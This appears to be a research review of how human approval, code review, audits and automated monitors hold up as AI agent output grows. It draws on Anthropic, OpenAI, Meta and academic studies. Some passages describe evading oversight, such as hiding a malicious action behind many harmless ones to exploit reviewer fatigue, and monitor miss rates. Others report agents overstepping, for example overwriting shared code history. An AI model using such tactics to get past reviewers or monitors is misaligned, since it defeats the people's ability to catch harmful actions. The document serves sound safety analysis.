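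The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reads each command before it runs, blocked 937 of them, or 89%, which is the catch rate given in the previous section. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

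In this study, adding human approval to the software would have caught few extra commands. The software blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six of the 116 that the software allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people had to approve each action in the earlier example and caught harmful ones at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 8.6 of the ten harmful actions a day would still get through, compared with 1.5 with the automated check. At the rate for long sessions, 9.5 would get through.

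There are good reasons to doubt that these exact figures apply elsewhere. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result to support its decision to make the automated check the default instead of manual approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted file wouldn't have hurt them. People who knew the code and cared about it would probably have caught more. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was watching, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect the kind of tester who clicks through 50 prompts quickly.

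The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. People working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the software.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

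Anthropic's most quoted figure is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't establish that many users click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If only one action in 50,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refused only harmful actions would approve 99.998% of prompts. At that rate, most of the 3% that users refuse must be actions they didn't want for some other reason.

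When Claude instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently read plans. They probably object mostly to what Claude will build and how, though, so the rejection rate doesn't mean that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan. Dhanorkar and others found that experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, which it may not be. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this work below.

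### Fatigue, habit and rare danger

Why would people catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on? The usual answer is fatigue, and Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what would follow if it is right. In Turan's model, a guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

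r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to miss dangerous actions. After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount per review (the slope, which Turan sets at 0.02) until it reaches a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action through the 25th review, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

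In this model, each extra request gives the reviewer a chance to catch a dangerous action but makes every later review less reliable. If the guard's scores are at all accurate, the actions with the lowest scores are rarely dangerous, so it is better to let those through and save the reviewer's attention for the rest. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of all dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action went to the reviewer.

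In the same model, an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

Turan tested no human reviewers, so none of this is evidence about people. Turan simulated the fatigue with the formula above and says that the optimum follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse. If they didn't, sending them every action would always be safest. Turan also had three language-model personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) label the 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This suggests that even a fresh reviewer has no single right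 answer to give, though the disagreement was measured only among models playing roles.

Anthropic's results support the model's prediction that reviewers catch less as they tire, but the catch rates are lower than the model assumes. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20%. Anthropic's testers caught 17% at their best. If that is typical, tiredness accounts for the smaller share of the dangerous commands that reviewers miss. A company that kept every reviewer fresh would catch 12 percentage points more of them than it would in long sessions, but would still miss about five in six.

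There is also some doubt about whether making decisions tires people in this way. A 2025 field study in *Communications Psychology* found no decision fatigue among health professionals. Approving permission prompts is a different kind of work, so people doing it may still tire, but the study is a reason to consider other explanations for Anthropic's decline.

One explanation is habituation, in which people stop responding to a signal that keeps repeating without consequences, even when they are well rested. Permission prompts all look alike, and the right response is nearly always yes. Habituation could also explain the low starting point, since professional testers may have clicked through thousands of prompts before the study began.

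Harmful actions are also rare. If one action in 50,000 is harmful, a developer who approves 100 a day would meet a harmful one about every two working years. The developer gets almost no practice at recognising danger, and each harmless prompt is evidence that the next will be harmless too. Approving quickly is then a fairly reasonable response to experience, even though it defeats the purpose of asking. Nurses and doctors, by contrast, see serious cases regularly.

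Anthropic's study can't separate these explanations, because fatigue, habit and the expectation of safety all grow with the number of prompts. An experiment could separate them. If the cause is fatigue, testers should recover after a break. If the cause is habituation, a prompt that looks different should restore their attention. If the cause is rarity, they should improve when the experimenters plant more dangerous commands among the same number of prompts. The cause matters to companies because shorter shifts would help with fatigue but do little about the other two. The 39% rejection rate for plans is weak evidence for habituation, because a plan takes more effort to read than a command and people still reject many of them, though plans also tend to come at the start of a task, when people are fresher.

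### What useful approval would need

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears away the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention within a session, and over months, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.

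They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim and reports that sound confident. Nobody has yet shown this happening with agents. It would be a serious problem, because approvals would become steadily less informative while the approval rate rose.

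A month earlier, Passi and Singh, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, listed what a person needs in order to step in: adequate knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to act in time. In their view, companies mostly offer the last of these, through pause buttons and confirmation prompts, and neglect the knowledge and visibility that would make those controls useful. They add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

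One example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. One task compared how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic scoring, and the researchers found the error only when they looked at how the agent had worked. Approving each command would probably not have helped, because every step was a harmless calculation and only someone who knew the right method and looked at the steps together could have seen the mistake.

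Both papers recommend that developers and deployers share the work that now falls on users. Mitchell and colleagues list measures such as making people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, rotating them between tasks, and assigning approval to someone who doesn't benefit from granting it. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This looks especially useful because it measures the catch rate directly, which few companies can otherwise do, and exposes reviewers to errors more often. Passi and Singh focus more on organisations. They want deployers to give overseers dedicated time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and to secure access to the vendor's logs before anything goes wrong.

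The case that oversight is failing is stronger than the case for these remedies. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from aviation, medicine and other kinds of automation, and some from developers' own accounts of being bored. They collected the remedies from earlier research, added a few of their own, and did not test the combination on people who supervise agents. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

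Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. About half of Claude Code's command-line users already have, in a way Mitchell and colleagues wouldn't welcome, by writing rules that let some commands skip the prompt. Another objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that regulations require human oversight now.

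A more practical reply to the critics of approval is that companies should ask for it less often and choose the occasions better, and neither paper rejects this. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if people review every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and showing related actions together. Anthropic has made the automated check its default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Waymo's fix after the power cut also relied on fewer requests.

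Suppose the company with 500,000 actions a day sends only the riskiest 500 to people, and those 500 include eight of the day's ten harmful actions. About one request in 60 is then harmful, up from one in 50,000. Someone who handles 100 requests a day will usually see a harmful one, which should make them less likely to approve requests out of habit or miss harmful ones because they are rare. At three minutes each, the 500 requests take 25 hours, so three or four people can handle them and still read what they approve.

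This approach works only if the company knows which actions are risky and the reviewers do much better than Anthropic's testers. On Turan's difficult examples, the guard program could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the eight harmful actions that reach them each day, 3.6 harmful actions a day get through, including the two that nobody looked at. If they catch 13.6%, 8.9 get through, slightly more than if the company asked about every action. Neither Anthropic nor Turan measured how well people do when requests are few and often serious, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

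Review work grows with the number of actions, even when the company chooses well which ones to send to people. At ten times the volume, the riskiest 0.1% of actions would produce 5,000 requests a day, which would take 250 hours to review and require more than 30 full-time reviewers. To keep to three or four reviewers, the company would have to send people one action in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, and rely on another control for the rest.

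## Reviewing finished work when output doubles

People can also check an agent's work after it has finished. An approval usually concerns a single step in the middle of a task, while in a *review* a person judges the whole result before anyone relies on it. The researchers with the fruit flies caught their agent's error this way. A company can also review a random sample of finished work and learn something about the rest, whereas approving a random tenth of an agent's payments does nothing to stop a bad one among the other nine-tenths.

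The best evidence on how review holds up as volume grows comes from software, because few other kinds of office work leave such complete records. Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes kept separate from the shared code until someone merges it. The hosting site records who wrote each pull request, who commented, who approved it and when, and whether someone later reverted (undid) the change.

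### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company reached that target in the tenth month. Its average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time about 90% were labeled as AI-written.

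To estimate how much of this AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI. They compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a developer's output rose 30% after adopting AI while those colleagues' output rose 10%, the estimated effect is about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). This is a staggered *difference-in-differences* design, called "staggered" because developers started in different months. Comparing developers with themselves matters because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else.

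Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause. Company-wide volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table shows how the company coped. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the change in each share by the growth in volume and assumes the starting shares apply to early 2025.

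| Pull requests that received | Share at the start | Share at the end | Growth in number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of unreviewed code probably rose even more.

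Much of the remaining review became lighter. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether an approval without comment followed a full reading or a quick click.

Review also became slower. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework. Among pull requests that got written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at its peak and 73 in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them were merged without written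 comments from a person, so the fall doesn't show that the backlog had cleared.

These review figures describe one company over time, without a comparison group. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code projects, where AI raised output most. Other companies may see a smaller surge.

### Review across GitHub

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written work by traces the tools leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. By the end, about 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The share of AI-written pull requests was at least that high, because many tools leave no trace.

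People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting each project by its number of regular contributors removes this gap. In June 2026, for example, the rates were 79% and 71% when every pull request counted equally, and both were 78% with the weighting.

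Suppose a project with 50 contributors reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written pull requests, and a project with two contributors reviews 20 of its 100. Counting pull requests equally gives a review rate of 50%. Weighting by contributors gives 78%, because the small project hardly affects the average. The gap in the real data evidently comes from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code with few people to review it. The weighted figure better describes the project a typical contributor works on. The unweighted figure is the right one for estimating how many failures get through, because an unreviewed change can do harm however few people work on the project.

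*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human participation. Yet in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% for agents' work and 30.8% for people's. These rates are far below 80% partly because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it.

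The content of human comments differed more between agents' and people's pull requests. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

Bodkin and colleagues use the label "fleet operators" for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. These accounts have the lowest review rates in their data. People reviewed about half of the accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024, under 30% from February 2026 and 20% in June. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of the work AI had written, so the fall may not show what happens when one person runs a fleet of agents. Much of the fall also comes from projects that entered the data later. In the 332 projects that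 were active throughout, the rate in June was 44%.

The overall review rate, calculated by adding up the published monthly counts for all accounts, fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. But in the 332 constant projects, it rose from 76% to 78% while monthly volume grew by half. Established projects therefore kept up with moderate growth, at least in the share of work reviewed.

Reviewers may have checked finished work less closely as output grew. Across the full set of projects, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 46% of their early-2024 level for work without a trace of AI and to 36% for work with one. Most of this drop is due to larger pull requests. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter for work without a trace of AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop, of 22%, as 400 regular reviewers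 of agents' code gained experience. This resembles the falling attention during approvals. However, most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones.

### Did less review do any harm?

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. If reverts are a good measure of failure, the company met the constant-rate standard. It did not keep the count constant, since reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

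He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon afterwards. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their effort on fixes.

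Perhaps much of the human review was unnecessary. Even before the order, reviewers approved about half of pull requests without a single comment, so dropping some of those reviews may have done little harm. Automated review had also spread to most of the code, although such software makes mistakes, and the next section examines how often.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, the average change doubled in length, and the share reviewed within a day fell. Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which scores each change for risk and has a language model read it. If every check passes, RADAR can merge the change without human review. The language model must rate its confidence that the change is of a safe kind, such as deleting unused code, at 8 out of 10 or higher. A set of instructions for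 Meta's coding agent qualifies only if changes made with it have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Meta selected them because they looked safe, so their rates would probably have been low under any kind of review. The results suggest that Meta can identify changes that don't need human review, but they provide little evidence about the changes that do.

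The other possibility is that reverts miss most of the damage. People revert a change when it visibly breaks something, usually soon after it goes live. They won't revert a change because of a security hole nobody has found, or because code that works today will be hard to change next year. When fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer problems, which would lower the revert rate even if the code were no better. He et al. acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

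The result on bug fixes also doesn't show whether either kind of code got worse when review became thinner. It compares AI-written pull requests with others from the same month, and people were equally likely to review both kinds, so it tests only whether AI's code needs more repair than other code.

Lost understanding is harder still to measure, and the best evidence is what developers report. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common, according to 47%, while 19% said it had become less common. And 49% said they more often met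 authors who couldn't explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said they met them less often.

Some answers were less negative. Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. They also reported fewer pull requests whose descriptions lacked needed context. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

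Using AI to review code didn't seem to solve the volume problem. Most respondents thought it had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely reason is that people with long queues turn to AI for help. When asked which other measures helped most, respondents most often named having authors check their own work before requesting a review. This moves some of the effort back to the people producing the work, so it should work better than adding reviewers as output grows.

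The evidence suggests that reviewing less did the company little harm through failures that show up within days or weeks. There is hardly any evidence on whether it caused slower damage. A company could gather some by exempting a random selection of pull requests from human review and tracking incidents and repair costs for a year or two.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues want AI developers to use *comprehension audits* to test directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be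 able to answer questions on each important point, though nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

If no one can, the developer has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals are supposed to face no penalty, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

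Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented team whose software ranks test runs of a model. Auditors choose the project because the team's output has tripled while review comments per line have fallen. The team leader says that the software leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, they find that it fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened. People had reviewed every pull request in the project on time.

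Audits are one of the few human checks that need not grow with the volume of work, because they cover only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The total amount of work doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer that doubled its output could keep the same number of audits.

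However, audits on this scale can detect only widespread problems. If one piece of work in 50,000 were harmful, reviewers would need about 230,000 audits to have a 99% chance of sampling a harmful one. Passing an audit also shows only that people understand their work, not that the work is right. In another of the invented examples, a team passes even though its analysis is flawed.

The idea is untested, but Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months. They expect it to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 per audit. Few people have the expertise to do these audits, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it.

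### Work without tests or an undo button

Software has protections that most other work lacks. Besides reviewing code, Meta runs automated tests on each change, releases it in stages, monitors the results and can quickly restore the previous version. These protections still work when a reviewer misses something, which may partly explain why reverts stayed flat at He and colleagues' company.

A bank that uses an agent to decide on loan applications can't test whether a refusal was correct. It may learn of a bad approval when the borrower defaults a year later, but it will probably never learn of a wrong refusal, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. Messages to customers are even harder to undo, because a customer may act on one within minutes. If an agent sends messages as soon as it writes them, no finished work is waiting for review, so the company has to choose between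 holding messages back and finding errors after they are sent.

Reviewers of this kind of work should face the same strain, because it comes from output growing faster than the hours people have for checking. The reassuring figures on reverts probably don't apply here, though. A bank that halved its review of loan decisions and saw no rise in complaints would have much weaker evidence of safety than a software company with a flat revert rate.

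Sampling may work better for loans than for code, because loan decisions are numerous and fairly alike. The bank could have staff decide 300 random applications a month without seeing the agent's answers. If they disagreed with the agent on 5%, the true rate of disagreement would be between about 3% and 8%, whether the agent handled 10,000 applications a month or 100,000. But 5% would be 500 applicants at the lower volume and 5,000 at the higher one, and the bank would still have to work out which applicants they were.

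## Letting software check the agents

A bank can estimate how often its agent gets loan decisions wrong by checking a random sample, but it has to check every decision to stop the wrong ones. Only software can do that as fast as agents work. An *automated check* is a program, often a second language model, that allows, blocks or flags an action without asking a person. A company with ten times as many agents can run ten times as many copies of the check, and they don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, the software's catch rate stayed the same no matter how long a session had lasted.

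Running more copies of the check solves the staffing problem, but computing costs still grow with volume, as does the number of harmless actions the check blocks by mistake. People have to investigate at least some of the alerts. The company also needs reason to trust the check, which may be a language model much like the agent it examines.

### A quick filter and a slower second look

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how the automated check in the company's coding agent works. Most actions don't go through the check. The agent can read and search files without it, because that changes nothing, and can edit files inside the project, because the user can undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project go through the check.

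The check starts with a quick filter. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then gives a one-word verdict on the proposed action, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it allows go ahead. When it flags an action, the model reads the same text again and reasons through the case before deciding, and only this second verdict can stop the action. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so Anthropic uses it only on actions the filter has flagged.

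Anthropic measured false alarms by running the check on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses with 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real oversteps | Misses, artificial leaks |
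| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning step cuts false alarms and raises misses, and the design makes this unavoidable. The reasoning step sees only what the filter has flagged, and all it can do is release some of it. From the published rates, it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flags and about 11% of the real oversteps. The combined miss rate is then

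6.6% + (93.4% × 11%) ≈ 17%

Suppose the company from the earlier examples sends all 500,000 of its daily actions through this check, and ten of them are harmful. The filter alone would block about 42,500 harmless actions and let 0.7 harmful ones through. With the reasoning step, it would block 2,000 harmless actions and let 1.7 harmful ones through. The reasoning step therefore lets through one more harmful action a day but avoids 40,500 false alarms. Most companies would accept that, since an agent blocked on one action in twelve won't finish much work. For actions that could do permanent damage, such as deleting a customer database, the filter alone might be the better choice.

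The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The 17% is also worse than the 11% that the same product missed in the experiment with testers, probably because the commands in that experiment were obviously dangerous, while these came from an eager agent trying to be helpful. If the company's control covers 95% of actions but catches 83% of the harmful ones it examines instead of 89%, 2.1 harmful actions a day get through, up from 1.5.

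In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a code change, and Claude might overwrite the change's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Such errors are hard to remove because the right judgement depends on what the user meant. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but no version was a net improvement.

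Giving the check more information worked better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more details about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

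### Two thousand false alarms a day

If people investigated all 2,000 wrongly blocked actions at three minutes each, they would need 100 hours a day, or 12 to 13 full-time staff. Ten times the volume would require about 125 staff. Only about one in 240 blocked actions would be harmful, so the investigators would see a long run of harmless cases, as do the people who approve permission prompts.

Claude Code avoids most of this work by sending the agent the reason for the block and telling it to find a safer way, so after a false alarm the agent usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

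This suits programming, where there is usually another way to do a task. When a refund agent's payment is blocked, the agent has no other way to pay the customer, so either a person reviews the case or the customer doesn't get the money. A company that moved its agents from programming to payments could therefore need far more staff to review blocked actions, even if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

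False alarms also make it hard to judge a check by how often it intervenes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so sessions of that length would produce about the same figure even if the check had never stopped anything harmful.

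To keep false alarms at 2,000 a day while volume grows tenfold, the company would need a false alarm rate of 0.04%. It could reach that rate by making the check more lenient, but then more harmful actions would pass, on top of the tenfold increase from volume alone. To keep both false alarms and missed harmful actions from rising, the company would need a more accurate check.

### Harm in real sessions

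Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is the closest thing to a test of the check in everyday use. The grading model scored the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action, each from 0 to 10. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, the score for deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

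At the time, users had to switch on the automated check themselves, so part of the gap may exist because they did riskier work under manual approval. Their choices could also have made the automated check look worse, because people tend to leave it running on long tasks that give an agent more chances to do damage.

The way Anthropic selected sessions may also have skewed the comparison. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and 10 sessions in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

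Some of the gap may also come from commands that nobody saw. Under manual approval, Claude Code applies the rules that users write to skip prompts, but it ignores the broadest of these rules when the automated check is on. In that case, the gap would reflect both the harm of letting commands skip all checks and the harm of relying on tired people.

The result agrees with the experiment about which mode is safer, but the size of the gap could easily be wrong. Using the check also seems to increase output. Anthropic reports that among business customers who had adopted it, users submitted about 25% more pull requests. These users also chose the mode themselves, so the check may not have caused the increase. If it caused even part of it, the check has moved some human work from approving commands to reviewing finished code.

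### What it costs to check everything

The fall in overhead that Srikumar and Nguyen cite, from 23% to about 1%, comes from a different Anthropic system, which screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic achieved this with the same two-stage design as Claude Code's check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded the many parts of a picture that plainly contained nothing of interest.

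The average cost of such a system is

cost per exchange = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of expensive check

In an intermediate version, a small model read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model about three times its size. If checking all the traffic with the larger model takes 1 unit of compute, this version took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small model used more than three-quarters of that because it had to read everything.

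Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a *linear probe*, a small formula that uses learned weights to add up numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply. In an example based on openly available models, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per word fragment than a small separate model, which makes the first term almost zero. The new version passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation was about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the one they report.

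The final system used 3.5% as much computing power as the original. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the original overhead at 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which fits its figure of roughly 1%. However, that figure is for traffic from Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model, and the same check would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper one. Screening conversations for weapons advice is also a narrower job than deciding whether an agent's action is what the user wanted, so the 1% figure may not hold for checking agents.

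The cheaper system wrongly refused fewer requests, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic first described. It also seemed at least as hard to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the new system were as weak as the old one, they would have found between three and four on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This is good evidence that making the system cheaper didn't badly weaken it, and modest evidence that the system improved.

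Even a 1% overhead grows with use, and so does the cost of storing records. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest borrowing from network security, where operators coped with rising traffic by recording only a sample, such as one data packet in 1,000. Sampling helps spot common problems, but for the company with ten harmful actions among 500,000 a day, a sample of one in 1,000 would include a harmful action only about once every 100 days.

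Their other suggestion is to match monitoring to risk, which they think companies can start doing now. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. At present, they argue, engineering budgets rather than risk decide what companies monitor. Concentrating on risk can save a lot of money, because a check that adds 20% to an agent's running costs adds only 1% overall if a company uses it only on the riskiest 5% of its work.

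The saving depends on knowing which agents are risky. The loan agent is easy to rate, but an assistant that summarises meetings can become riskier when somebody gives it permission to send email, and a company with thousands of agents may not notice the change. Risk ratings therefore have to be updated whenever an agent's permissions change, which requires the registries and ownership records that large fleets already need.

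Srikumar and Nguyen also consider the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions depend on someone having predicted the failure, while monitoring can also catch unexpected ones. But restrictions have a clear advantage in handling volume, because withholding a permission produces no alerts to review, however many actions the agent takes.

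### How much OpenAI monitors

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on monitoring at scale. In March 2026 it reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor was one of its strongest models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning. It had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of records, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

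That is at most one moderate alert in 20,000 records, few enough for a small team to review. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 alerts take about 330 hours. But a low count can mean that agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported on their own, but that is a fairly easy test because employees notice only some of what goes wrong.

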